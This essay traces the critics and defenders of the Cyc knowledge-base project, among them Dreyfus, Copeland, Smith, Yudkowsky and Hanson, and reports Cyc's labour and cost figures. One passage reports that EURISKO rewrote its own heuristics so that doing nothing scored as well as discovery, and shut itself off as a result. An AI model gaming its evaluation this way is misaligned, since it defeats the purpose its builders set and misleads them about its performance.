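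Lenat answered worries about the ontology in 2022 with a story about the Japanese EDR project. Its designers first divided everything into things with souls and things without, which put large trees and small trees in different categories. They then had to state twice that trees need water and sunlight. Lenat concluded that a poor ontology makes a knowledge base longer but does no worse damage. That is true of a badly placed boundary such as EDR's, but not of the definition of gold, which would allow false conclusions however many extra statements the builders wrote.

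A contradiction in a knowledge base is serious because, in standard logic, any statement follows from it. Suppose a knowledge base contains both "the gun is loaded" and "the gun is not loaded". The second statement implies that either the gun is not loaded or the world ended ten minutes ago. The first statement rules out the gun being unloaded, so the world ended ten minutes ago. When two conclusions conflicted, Cyc selected the one with the shorter chain of inference, but this does not block the absurd conclusion, which takes only a couple of steps to reach. Copeland showed that Cyc's restrictions on the form of its inferences did not block it either.

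Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect a very large knowledge base to be consistent as a whole. They compared it to a landscape of separately supported buttes, where a tremor under one leaves the others standing. Copeland thought this looked "like quicksand", because Cyc's main attraction was that knowledge from one subject could help with another, and the same connections would spread errors. When Cyc could not tell which of two conflicting assertions to reject, he saw three options: stop and wait for a person, set aside everything involved in the conflict, or carry on regardless. Setting assertions aside makes more of the knowledge base unusable when much else depends on them. By 1995, according to Lenat, Cyc had inferred and stored millions of statements beyond the million that people had entered, so many statements could depend on one bad assertion.

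Contradictions in Cyc were probably less dangerous than Copeland feared. Microtheories kept most contradictory statements apart. Even within a single microtheory, a contradiction supports any absurd conclusion and its opposite equally well, so a program that compares arguments on both sides ought to find a tie, whereas Copeland expected it to "answer Yes to anything". But the program would still be unable to answer, and somebody would have to find the cause.

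Dreyfus argued that identifying relevant facts would get harder as Cyc grew. To understand a sentence in a particular situation, Cyc would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might matter in situations of that type, and then work out which of them matter in this one. Each step would get harder with more facts and more rules to guide the search. People, by contrast, recall what is relevant more easily as they learn more about a person or subject. Lenat had admitted that search programs naturally slow down as they grow, and planned to add "meta-knowledge", or knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that these extra rules were only more facts to search through and might make the problem worse.

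A larger knowledge base need not be slower to search, because a program with a good index can look up an entry without reading the rest. Cyc used specialised inference modules and microtheories to narrow its searches. The difficulty is knowing which entry to look up. Lenat and Feigenbaum had chosen to put off that problem, and Dreyfus was criticising the weakest part of their case when he raised it. But he had no measurements of Cyc, and the fact that human memory handles the problem well does not show that a program with written rules must handle it badly.

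### Common sense as a skill

Dreyfus wrote his 1992 introduction partly to make up for his interview in the public television series *The Machine That Changed the World*. The series had set it against an interview with Lenat, who gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success, far above the original odds that Thompson later reported. Dreyfus felt he had seemed "dubious but ill-informed", so he used the introduction to explain why he thought the project was doomed.

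Dreyfus begins with an account of how people acquire skills, which he took from his brother Stuart. Beginners at chess follow rules about features that anyone can identify, such as control of the centre. With more experience they notice larger patterns, such as a weakness on the king's side, and a grandmaster simply sees the move. Dreyfus saw no reason to think the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules. Feigenbaum had argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously, which Dreyfus compared to claiming that every cyclist rides on invisible training wheels.

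He thought people are experts at everyday life in the same sense. Years of crawling and walking around rooms have given them a feel for what matters there, so they walk into an ordinary room without consulting the facts that rooms have floors and that walls can have windows. They ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and the windows unless it is hot. On this view, the facts in a knowledge base describe a skill from outside and do not fully capture it. A visitor to a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room might have all of those facts and still not know what to pay attention to or how to behave.

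Lenat could reply that Cyc only had to read, and that reading does not require social skill. Dreyfus tried to answer this with an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies, a person who receives a gift must give something different in return, and must wait before doing so. Handing back an identical object at once amounts to refusing the gift. Cyc's builders could easily enter these rules. But how long to wait and what to give are matters of style, and someone with a good feel for them can give a kind of gift nobody has given before that everyone recognises as exactly right. Stories describe such occasions, so a knowledge base without this skill would not understand those stories, and would fail at the reading Lenat wanted it to do.

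Lenat used a short test passage to show how many facts a reader needs: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." He asked how a program could tell that "it" means the dog, and what would change if the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it." Dreyfus thought readers imagine what they would feel in Mary's place, and know from having bodies how to get closer to something behind glass, without consulting any facts about dogs and windows. Lenat's team planned to describe perception, emotion and motion in just enough detail for Cyc to understand people who perceive, feel and move. Dreyfus called this dogmatic because nobody had shown that such a description was possible.

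The television programme included a reply to the claim that intelligence needs a body. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who could not use her hands to read braille, and who acquired common sense from books read to her by others. Dreyfus pointed out that she still had feelings, a body that others moved around in the world, and long practice in dealing with people. These are real differences from a computer, but the case still weakened his argument, because if a person can do without sight and the use of her hands, it is much less obvious which part of having a body intelligence requires. Dreyfus concluded only that bodily skill and imagination may be necessary, and that Lenat had assumed otherwise.

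Dreyfus was just as doubtful about analogy, which Cyc was supposed to rely on to learn. To find good analogies, Lenat advised looking for more shared properties wherever two things already showed some unexplained similarity. But any two things are alike in countless ways, and a program needs a way to tell which similarities matter. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, "Sally is a block of ice". Listing the properties of ice does not explain the metaphor, because blocks of ice are neither emotional nor unemotional, and if the shared property is "unresponsive", a bonfire is unresponsive too. Lenat believed that layers of metaphor eventually rest on simple physical ideas such as up, inside, cold and pain. Dreyfus remarked that people know all of these through having a body, which did not seem to bother Lenat.

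Even a correct account of how people use common sense would not settle whether Cyc could work. People may see a good chess move without following rules, and a computer may find the same move by calculation. Dreyfus acknowledged that nobody had proved Lenat's approach impossible, but he argued that there was no longer any reason to expect it to succeed. Researchers had long defended symbolic AI on the grounds that nobody could say what else the mind might be doing. Neural networks, which learn from examples and need no rules relating one feature to another, were now a possible alternative. Lenat could still build the machine and see whether it worked.

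Language models without bodies now handle passages like the one about Mary with ease, so understanding them does not require bodily experience, contrary to Dreyfus's view. But the models learned this from enormous amounts of text, without anyone encoding the facts by hand. This fits Dreyfus's suggestion that common sense comes from experience of a great many typical cases better than it fits Lenat's plan.

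Smith's *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) was a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum's long paper and appeared directly after it in the same volume of the journal Artificial Intelligence. Smith argued that what a statement means depends on how and where someone uses it. For example, a note on a shop door may read "Back in ten minutes" all day, but a customer cannot tell when the shop will reopen without knowing when the shopkeeper left. Cyc could record the time and place as further assertions in a microtheory, but those assertions would also need something to connect them to a particular door on a particular afternoon. A knowledge base whose terms get their content from links to one another has no such connection. Adding assertions therefore does not meet Smith's objection, which concerns grounding and applies equally to every assertion.

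Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had similar concerns. He argued around 1990 that researchers should begin with simple robots that sense and act in real surroundings, and build more complex abilities on top of these, without a central store of facts. He was criticizing symbolic AI in general, but the criticism applied to Cyc as an extreme case of such a store. Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, took a related approach in two programs that played computer games. Dreyfus quotes Chapman's slogan that "the world is its own best representation", which means, for example, that a robot that can look at a cup does not need an assertion about where the cup is.

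This saves a kitchen robot a good deal of work but helps very little with reading. Chapman's examples concerned what is physically present, and he said that one mostly need not worry about the past or the distant future. Lenat's sentences about Napoleon and Wellington concern only the past, and a reader cannot learn why Wellington was sad by looking around. Dreyfus sympathised with Agre and Chapman, but he also had reservations because their programs responded only to features that the programmers had already picked out as relevant, and could not learn new ones. The programmers had avoided writing down facts about the world, but they were still deciding by hand which features were relevant, a judgment Dreyfus thought Cyc could never make.

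### The 1993 reviews and the reply

In 1990 Lenat and Guha published a book about the project, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. The field took it seriously enough that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* ran six reviews of it, followed by a 26-page reply, according to dblp's listing for Volume 61 (1993). The reviewers were McDermott, Robert Neches, Douglas Skuce, John Sowa, Mark Tuttle, and Charles Elkan and Russell Greiner, who wrote together.

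Elkan and Greiner (1993), in *Book Review*, examined the main decisions behind CycL and asked how anyone might validate claims about Cyc's performance. Greiner had worked with Lenat at Stanford on the language from which CycL developed. The question about validation is separate from any claim that Cyc would not scale, and in a way comes before it, because without an agreed test neither Lenat nor his critics could show whether Cyc was getting better or worse as it grew.

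Guha and Lenat's reply, *Re: CycLing Paper Reviews*, described Cyc as "not an experiment whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis" but an engineering effort to construct something useful. This is a reasonable way to describe a company's product, and it would make the project's slow progress less damaging to the theory behind it. But it is hard to reconcile with their statement three years earlier, in 1990, quoted by Copeland, that failure might "give us an indication about whether the symbolic paradigm is flawed".

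Cyc's developers answered that they were building a shared resource for many other programs to draw on. They thought such a resource might eventually be enough, but did not promise that Cyc would be intelligent by itself. This standard is lower but more concrete, because one can ask whether other programs used Cyc and whether they worked better as a result.

Cyc's defenders did admit to one central assumption in their reply, that content was the bottleneck in AI. They wrote that researchers could get only so far by adjusting "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation), and that sooner or later somebody had to "bite the Content bullet". This had been the view behind Cyc from the beginning, and they restated it more than they defended it. McDermott, Smith and Dreyfus argued that more content in this form would not be enough, which is compatible with an intelligent system needing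 a lot of content.

Guha and Lenat answered criticism of the design itself by saying that the code was scaffolding for the content. They had changed the language and the programs only when some assertion or behaviour proved too awkward for the existing version, and they expected to go on doing so. The move from frames to logic supports them on this point. The policy works when people notice a fault while entering an assertion, as they did with the limits of frames. It works less well against the faults Copeland described, which people can enter without difficulty and which cause trouble only later, in combination with other assertions. By the time that trouble appears, a million assertions may depend on the existing language and programs.

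### Forecasts and verdicts

Nearly all of these arguments predate Cyc's results. McDermott had written his critique by the summer of 1986, when Cyc was about two years old. Smith published his in 1991 and Dreyfus in 1992, the project's seventh and eighth years. Dreyfus called symbolic AI as a whole a "degenerating research program" because of its past record, but he could only forecast how Cyc would turn out. He noted that the project had five more years to run and thought the dream behind it would very likely be over by the end of the century. MIT Press was still printing his book in 1999, so its readers around 2000 were reading a prediction about Cyc from 1992. Copeland published in 1997, but he mostly analysed design documents from about 1990 and reported no trials of the system.

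Skeptics who said hand-encoding would not scale were right that Cyc would miss its deadline, but so was everyone who expected it to fall short for some other reason. If labour was the only obstacle, Cyc should have done well on subjects its staff had already covered. If assertions interfered with each other, adding one should have become harder as their number grew. If common sense is not made of statements, Cyc should have done poorly even on subjects it covered thoroughly. The missed deadline is compatible with all three explanations, so deciding among them takes other evidence, such as how much work each entry took or the test that the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt gave Cyc in 1994. Before the outcome was known, Copeland warned that the project might collapse under the sheer difficulty of the task and leave people "little the wiser" about whether its basic assumptions were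 true.

From the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, writers who summed up Cyc tended to call it controversial rather than a failure. Yuret's *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (1996) called it "monumental but controversial". A 2001 textbook on intelligent databases by Elisa Bertino, Barbara Catania and Gian Piero Zarri described it as "one of the most controversial endeavors of the artificial intelligence history". Robin Hanson's defence of Cyc in 2001 suggests that the project had doubters at the time.

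In his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" because its need for new knowledge never ended and it could not develop on its own. Both criticisms are judgments about Cyc's record rather than predictions, and Lenat had staked the project on avoiding both problems. Neither criticism depends on Dreyfus's view that common sense is a skill, and someone who thought Lenat's method was sound but far too slow could accept both.

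## The AGI builders' case that Cyc's representation was at fault

Several people planning intelligent machines around 2000 believed that Cyc had failed because its builders left something out, so they still expected people to design such a machine. Of these, Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed Cyc most directly. He was a self-taught AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in July 2000 to build a "seed AI", a term he had coined.

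Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of what earlier AI had left out in a long chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He argued that researchers had given their programs names for concepts without the machinery that makes a human concept work. He wrote the chapter for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin later published as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel was himself a builder, first of Webmind and then of its successor, Novamente.

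### Admiring EURISKO and doubting Cyc

Opinions of Cyc worsened during the 1990s on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technologies. Porter (1996) introduced the project there in neutral to hopeful terms, using the example of a person who claims to be 18 and to have held the same job for 20 years, a contradiction that a narrow expert system would miss. In July 1999 another member told Yudkowsky that Cyc was looking more and more like "a failed project", and wished Lenat had stayed with EURISKO, which might have developed common sense from experience, as babies do, without people supplying it.

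That post also quoted a story of Lenat's that makes EURISKO look less promising. Lenat would leave the program running overnight and sometimes find that it had shut itself off by morning. It had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Lenat eventually added a heuristic against this that EURISKO could not modify.

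Yudkowsky admired EURISKO even more, and in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) he called it the best existing example of a seed AI or of any AI. He expected a seed AI to take a huge amount of original programming and design, and he rejected the idea that "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge" would be enough. He thought earlier researchers had small projects and weak computers, so they favoured theories like this one, which promised success with what they had. This explanation doesn't fit Cyc very well, since Lenat had planned from the start for a decade of work by a large staff.

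Lenat and Yudkowsky agreed that there was no simple equation for intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum had made fun of colleagues who wanted the Maxwell's equations of thought, and Yudkowsky called the same hope "physics envy". But Lenat thought the complexity was mostly in the knowledge and that researchers already understood reasoning well enough, whereas Yudkowsky thought it was mostly in the design, which had to combine many specialised parts that depended on one another.

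In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky complained that nobody had reused EURISKO's ideas. He found it strange that heuristics able to modify other heuristics had almost disappeared from AI, and that even Cyc apparently did without them. He thought the field had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when it was a partial success and a useful tool. He did not address Lenat's reason for moving on, which was that EURISKO had stopped making discoveries because it knew too little. He also had limited means of judging the program. In December 1999 he told the Extropians list that he did not have the 1983 article about it, and that he had emailed Lenat at Cycorp and got no response.

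### What Cyc would know without the names

Yudkowsky stated his objection to Cyc most plainly in July 2001, after the Los Angeles Times feature set off a discussion on the list. One member hoped that Cyc could help speech recognition programs tell "I scream" from "ice cream". Yudkowsky replied that Cyc did not understand the sentences people entered, because it did not understand the words. He thought that parsing "the ball is red" perfectly was little use without a visual cortex, a concept of redness abstracted from experience, and an image of a typical ball. He allowed that Cyc might understand words like "before", "cause" or "supercategory", whose meaning is itself a matter of logic or of relations in a network.

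Samantha Atkins, another member, answered two days later that Cyc might well know a ball as a spherical object used in various games, and red as a colour with certain relations to other colours. But those definitions rely on "spherical", "game" and "colour", which are further terms in the same knowledge base. In 2002 Yudkowsky compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, a comparison he borrowed from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

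Yudkowsky's test was to give every term in such a system a random new name. He claimed that nobody could then work out whether G0025 had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". Four assertions in the style of CycL are enough to try it:

```
(isa MyLunch Hamburger)
(genls Hamburger Food)
(genls Chair Furniture)
(disjointWith Food Furniture)
```

With every name replaced, they become:

```
(R1 G0024 G0025)
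(R2 G0025 G0026)
(R2 G0027 G0028)
(R3 G0026 G0028)
```

If someone renames the terms in the inference engine's rules in the same way, the engine's answers don't change except for the names. It still concludes that G0024 is a G0026 and not a G0028, which used to mean that my lunch is food and not furniture. The English names had no effect on the reasoning and only helped people read it.

Some of the meaning survives in the engine's inferences. Whenever a thing belongs to the collection on the left of R2, the engine concludes that it also belongs to the collection on the right. This inference shows that R2 means "is a narrower category than", which supports Yudkowsky's exception for "supercategory". His other exceptions are more doubtful. "Before" forms chains, but so do "larger than" and "north of", so chaining doesn't distinguish it from them. Copeland had shown that Cyc's version of "cause"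 was only a label on an ordinary implication.

Nothing in the four lines connects G0025 with hamburgers. G0024 could be my office chair, G0025 "chair", G0026 "furniture", G0027 "hamburger" and G0028 "food", and all four assertions would still be true. Adding more assertions does not immediately help. If someone adds that people eat hamburgers, the new relation could just as well be "sit on", because people sit on chairs. If someone adds that hamburgers contain beef and that beef comes from cows, the assertions could also mean that chairs contain wood and that wood comes from trees.

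The second reading stops working once the knowledge base also contains the assertion that cows eat grass, using the same relation as for people and hamburgers, because trees would then have to sit on something. In 2008 a commenter on Hanson's blog generalized this objection with an idea from cryptography. A short coded message can have many possible meanings, but a long enough one has only one that makes sense. Similarly, a large network of renamed assertions might fit the real world in only one way, even if finding that fit took an enormous amount of computing. So Yudkowsky's claim, though right about four assertions, may well be wrong about a million.

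The objection doesn't answer all of Yudkowsky's argument. Whoever decodes the network has to compare it with what they already know about cows and trees, and Cyc had no such knowledge outside the network. Lenat's team had used nearly the same test in 1985 to criticise expert systems, whose rules would work identically if their terms were replaced with F083 and F002. The team's remedy was to add many more links between terms, but Yudkowsky thought more links of the same kind would not give the terms any more meaning.

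Language models weaken Yudkowsky's argument as well as Dreyfus's. A model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, so it starts in much the same position as a reader of the renamed assertions. Relations between symbols can evidently support much more than Yudkowsky expected in 2001. But the models extracted those relations themselves, which fits his separate claim that a system has to learn its concepts.

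### The machinery under a concept

Yudkowsky thought the worst mistake in AI was to imitate a high-level process without the lower levels that produce it. He used addition as an example. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers column by column, and each column has only eight possible cases because it contains two binary digits and a carry. Researchers who did not know this might try to build an adding machine by entering facts, such as that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. Each number has 2³² possible values, so they would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion.

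Yudkowsky's imagined researchers would have their own version of the common sense problem. They would recruit volunteers over the Internet to enter sums, and philosophers would debate how the symbol "thirty-seven" gets its meaning. The use of volunteers resembles Lenat's plans for OpenCyc, although Yudkowsky names no project in this passage. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and that it did not prove real AI had made the same mistake.

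The analogy is also unfair to Cyc in a way he did not mention. Cyc could hold general rules as well as separate facts, and one general assertion about occupations had saved its builders from writing about a million specific ones. A few general rules of logic define addition for all whole numbers, and someone could write them in CycL. The analogy therefore applies only to subjects that seem to need an endless number of general rules.

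Movement may be such a subject. Yudkowsky took examples from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. If you have followed a route to your present location, you have been at every earlier point on it. If X passes Y on the way from A to B, X is now closer to B than Y is. Cyc could store each of these as a rule, but it would need others for travellers who turn back, take a side road or tow one another. A program that can picture the route can work all this out from the picture without storing any of these rules. Such a program might also have avoided Cyc's mistake about the melted bronze statue, since its picture would show a puddle, but it would still have to recognise that a puddle is not a statue.

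Yudkowsky called a system of this kind a sensory modality, and found that people confused it with a microtheory of vision. A microtheory would contain statements about edges, colours and shadows, whereas a modality detects these features and can run in reverse to produce mental images. He had in mind the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who described vision as a series of stages leading from a flat image to solid objects.

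Yudkowsky held this view before he made his remarks about Cyc on the list. When Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his first long design document, its contents included a section on grounding as opposed to "symbols and stochastics". In a passage from the document that came up in a later exchange about seed AI, he praised Marr's intermediate stages as orderly layers of features that took "a lot of computer code". He wanted similar layers for understanding programs, so that an AI could perceive the structure of its own code.

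Yudkowsky placed concepts above the modalities, then thoughts made of concepts, and finally deliberation, the sequences of thoughts that people use to plan and explain. Source code was the lowest level. He used the phrase "triangular light bulb" to show how much is involved in applying a concept. Asked to imagine one, he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. To produce that image, his mind had to choose the triangle's shape and ignore its colour or line width, notice that a triangle is flat and a bulb is not, and replace the triangle with a pyramid. It then had to notice that sharp glass cuts people, and smooth the edges. He offered this as an illustration, not as evidence, because introspection is unreliable and misses most of the process.

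Cyc could make a new term for a glass pyramid by combining existing terms, as it did for liquid nitrogen. The new term would be grammatical, but the inference engine would have no model of the pyramid to inspect. It could infer that the edges were sharp only if some assertion about glass and shapes happened to imply it.

### The debt to Hofstadter

Yudkowsky credited this way of thinking about symbols largely to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter asked what a symbol is made of, while most discussions of grounding started with symbols and asked how to connect them to the world. Yudkowsky called the answer "symbolstuff", a pattern that can both recognise things in sensory data and shape mental images. He thought a program without it did not really have symbols.

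Yudkowsky's chapter also borrows some of Hofstadter's vocabulary, including "slippage" and "codelet". Copycat, a program Hofstadter developed with Melanie Mitchell, solves letter puzzles such as this one: if abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after z. One elegant answer is wyz, which changes the first letter instead of the last and moves backwards instead of forwards. Hofstadter called such a change of concept under pressure a slippage, and the small pieces of code that carry out the program's operations codelets.

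Copycat also shows that rigid concepts and a lack of perception are separate problems. The program has no vision, and its makers entered its few dozen concepts by hand, including "successor" and "opposite", but it can still adapt those concepts to a new case. Someone who thought Cyc's concepts were too rigid could therefore try to make them more flexible without giving Cyc a visual system or having it learn everything from experience.

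### Why entering better concepts would not help

Yudkowsky did not think a better format would make hand entry work. He said the second-worst error in AI was confusing what designers can build in with what a system must learn. People have evolved circuits for detecting edges and motion, but they learn the concept of a butterfly from butterflies they have seen, and it stays connected to those memories, to typical examples and to related ideas such as fluttering. He expected a hand-made butterfly concept to be poorer even if its programmer understood all the levels, because no programmer would have the patience to supply so many connections.

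He saw two further problems with content that programmers supply. The system may be unable to alter it, because its own processes could never have produced it. The content may also be unconnected to what the system would have learned while working it out. A child who works out that unsupported things fall also learns a good deal about holding and dropping them, which a program that is simply given the rule does not learn.

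These are claims about how minds work, and Cyc's record did little to test them. Yudkowsky conceded a similar weakness in the evidence against AI without senses. He wrote that researchers had tried it without success, but pointed out that the same argument would count against AI that cannot recognise faces or walk on two legs. A failed system lacks many things that people have, and its failure does not show which of them mattered. He therefore relied on his theory of what the senses contribute to thought, which no working program had yet confirmed.

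Yudkowsky also had theoretical reasons for optimism. Human designers can plan several parts together, whereas natural selection can add a part only if it is useful immediately. He expected even a feeble mind with the right parts to help build a better one. In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* by writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." His estimate of the work required also changed quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* originally called for an open-source effort and a new industry, aiming for a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. In a note added after July 2000, he called much of this obsolete because a private team might now be enough.

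### Where the builders' diagnoses differed

Yudkowsky attacked semantic nets, but he still wanted programmers to build much of an AI by hand. He thought they could write the sensory modalities directly. In September 1999 he described modules full of hand-written codelets for subjects such as causality and similarity, and insisted that they did not contain knowledge about cars or the French Revolution. He also allowed programmers to create some early concepts, provided they used the AI's own concept-forming tools and the AI replaced the results as soon as it could. Applied to Cyc, his position accepted hand-designed architecture but rejected nearly all hand-entered knowledge.

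Voss, an entrepreneur, defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything" and called for a system that acquires knowledge and improves its abilities through self-directed learning (Voss 2002). By that standard, Cyc's main defect was that people had to do its learning for it. Voss's plan still depended on people to design the highly adaptive system that would do the learning.

Pei Wang, who had studied under Hofstadter at Indiana University, made uncertainty central to his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It treats every belief as provisional and gives it two numbers based on evidence. If w is the amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the part that supports it, then

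frequency = w⁺ / w  and  confidence = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. After observing ten birds, nine of which fly, the system gives "birds fly" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After a hundred birds, ninety of which fly, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.99. Cyc's builders had abandoned numerical certainties because people would have had to invent them. Wang's system calculates them, but it needs experience to calculate them from.

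Wang also disagreed with Yudkowsky about meaning. In NARS, a term's meaning consists of its relations to other terms, as long as the system has acquired those relations through its own experience. Wang therefore accepted a network of terms but objected to having people write it. He designed the logic himself, including its rules of inference, and left most of the content to experience.

Goertzel kept even more of what Cyc had. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, a review of his work, Goertzel (2021) lists logical reasoning, program learning and clustering among the processes in his designs. Novamente was already an attempt to combine several such methods, with probabilities attached to its statements. On this view, logic is a reasonable part of a mind but causes problems when it has to do almost everything.

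The builders blamed Cyc's representation, and all four still supported designing a mind deliberately. But Yudkowsky also rejected entering knowledge by hand, even with a better representation. The builders differed over representation too. Yudkowsky regarded semantic nets as "poisonous" to AI research, while Wang and Goertzel both built systems around networks of terms and formal inference. They might well have disagreed about how to fix the same failed answer from Cyc.

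### An answer from Cycorp

In May 2002, Cycorp employee Stephen Reed responded to this criticism on SL4, a mailing list he had just joined, which Yudkowsky had started for discussing advanced AI and its consequences. Reed wrote that Yudkowsky had described the shortcomings of semantic nets well, and acknowledged that Cyc's average of 10 assertions per term was "very far short" of what an AI needs to know about a concept. He added that Cyc did distinguish between an object inside the program and the thing in the world it refers to.

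That distinction helps avoid confusion, for example between a person and the database record about that person. It does not answer the renaming argument, because Cyc has to express the distinction with more terms of its own. Reed's figure of 10 is more revealing, because the admission suggests that a concept needed much more of the same kind of content, whereas Yudkowsky thought it needed a different kind.

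Reed also listed features Cyc still lacked, including reinforcement learning, goal-directed behaviour, self-initiated tasks, a robust understanding of ordinary language, and self-modifying code. Cyc was far from the self-directed learner Voss wanted. Even its coverage of English was limited for a system that was supposed to learn by reading. Cyc had over 100,000 terms but a lexicon of only 10,000 English ones, although it also included WordNet, a large electronic dictionary.

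Reed thought the knowledge base could still lead to a seed AI. Cycorp would first extend Cyc's vocabulary so that it could describe its own behaviour, then let the knowledge base control some of that behaviour, and finally develop the result into a seed AI. The first two steps resemble EURISKO, which could work on its own heuristics. They would have answered Yudkowsky's complaint that Cyc ignored EURISKO's ideas, and this time the program would have had a million assertions to draw on. Reed did not explain how the last step, which contains most of the difficulty, would work.

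Hanson had defended Cyc more boldly on the Extropians list in June 2001, arguing that if Cyc eventually succeeded, other AI researchers should have to explain why they had not helped to improve it. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that nobody could blame researchers for trying several paths when they did not know which one would work. He thought Cyc was good at combining facts it already had, but that it seemed to have a particular fact only if someone had entered it.

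### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The disagreement came up again in a late 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which they and colleagues later collected as a book. Yudkowsky had written that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had made it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson asked him to explain what was wrong with Lenat's own reasons for starting Cyc. Yudkowsky answered with the titles of five of his essays. One of them, *Artificial Addition*, shares its name and main idea with the 2002 thought experiment, so he was restating his earlier position rather than making a new reply to Lenat.

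Hanson responded in December 2008 with *I Heart Cyc*. He agreed with the lesson Lenat had drawn from EURISKO, that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it. He accepted that people could criticise many of Cyc's choices, such as its language-like representation, its use of encyclopedia articles and its secrecy. But he thought any project of that size would attract such complaints, and he did not think it obvious that any of the choices had been seriously wrong.

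Yudkowsky's explanation of EURISKO's limits was closer to Lenat's than this exchange suggests. He said the program lacked "insight", which he described as the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities. Lenat also thought EURISKO had lacked knowledge. They disagreed about whether people could supply that knowledge by writing statements.

Hanson found three main points relevant to Cyc in the five essays. The first was that researchers had wasted time on messy non-monotonic logics, when Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities, work much better. The second was that knowing how to derive specific knowledge from general principles is better than receiving it piece by piece. The third was that words depend on a lot of hidden mental machinery. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this. Hanson was probably right about general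 principles, since Cyc's builders preferred general assertions wherever they could find them. The point about logic fits Cyc less well, because its assertions were true by default and its builders had given up on numerical certainties. The point about hidden machinery is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's views, since such machinery would be an obvious candidate for the undiscovered control structure that he and Feigenbaum had thought unnecessary.

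Yudkowsky added in the comments that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He considered a chimpanzee's mind far more sophisticated than Cyc, so he saw no reason to think that Cyc understood the equivalent assertion. Hanson replied that computers already did many things no chimpanzee could learn, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from. Hanson's reply is fair if the aim is a useful program, but it leaves open whether such a program would ever understand what it was told, as Lenat's plan required.

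Another commenter, Marcello, compared an assertion in Cyc to a dollar bill on an island where nobody has ever seen money. The bill has value only among people who will trade for it, just as information counts as knowledge only for a system that can use it. He pointed out that people had written hundreds of books that could help a motivated reader become a strong amateur at the board game Go, but nobody had written a program that played at that level. Programmers had plenty of written knowledge, so something else must have been missing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero supported his point in 2017, when it became stronger than any human player with only the rules of the game and practice against itself. However, Go is a closed world with exact rules, so this result is weaker evidence about everyday common sense.

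If Hanson was right that architecture mattered less than Yudkowsky thought, an AI was less likely to become vastly more intelligent in a short time by redesigning itself. Hanson also granted that Cyc seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense, and that this gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. Even so, he thought programs should be able to use Cyc's contents well before they could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was more structured and easier to parse. Language models later learned to use ordinary writing without first taking in a knowledge base like Cyc's.

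## Whether adding knowledge became easier as Cyc grew

If Lenat was right, knowledge should have become easier to add as Cyc grew, whereas Copeland and Dreyfus expected growth to bring more trouble. The best test would have been to compare the average time people took to enter the same kind of assertion in, say, 1990, 1995 and 2000. Cycorp does not seem to have published these figures, so the evidence is indirect.

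### Labour, money and assertions

The totals that Lenat and journalists reported are round numbers:

| Date | Assertions | Person-years | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 500,000 "entries" | | |
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 | |
| 1998 | Slightly under 1 million | | |
| June 2001 | 1.4 million | 500 | 50 million |
| March 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | 60 million |

The 1995 figures come from Lenat, who wrote of "a person-century of effort". The 2001 figures come from Hiltzik, and the 2002 figures for labour and money come from Stanford Magazine.

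Dividing 1.5 million assertions by 600 person-years gives 2,500 per person-year, or one every 48 minutes in a 2,000-hour working year. By then Lenat was aiming for 100 million. At the same rate, the other 98.5 million would have taken about 39,400 person-years, or about 600 years for Cycorp's staff of 65. This isn't a fair forecast, because Lenat expected the rate to rise, but to finish in ten years the same staff would have had to add assertions about 60 times as fast.

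Lenat estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes. At that pace, 1.5 million rules would have taken 1,000 person-years, well over the 600 that the whole project had used, including programming. If the estimate and the project total are both right, many of the assertions were not rules that somebody wrote one by one. Simple facts take less thought, and one person can enter a batch of similar ones quickly.

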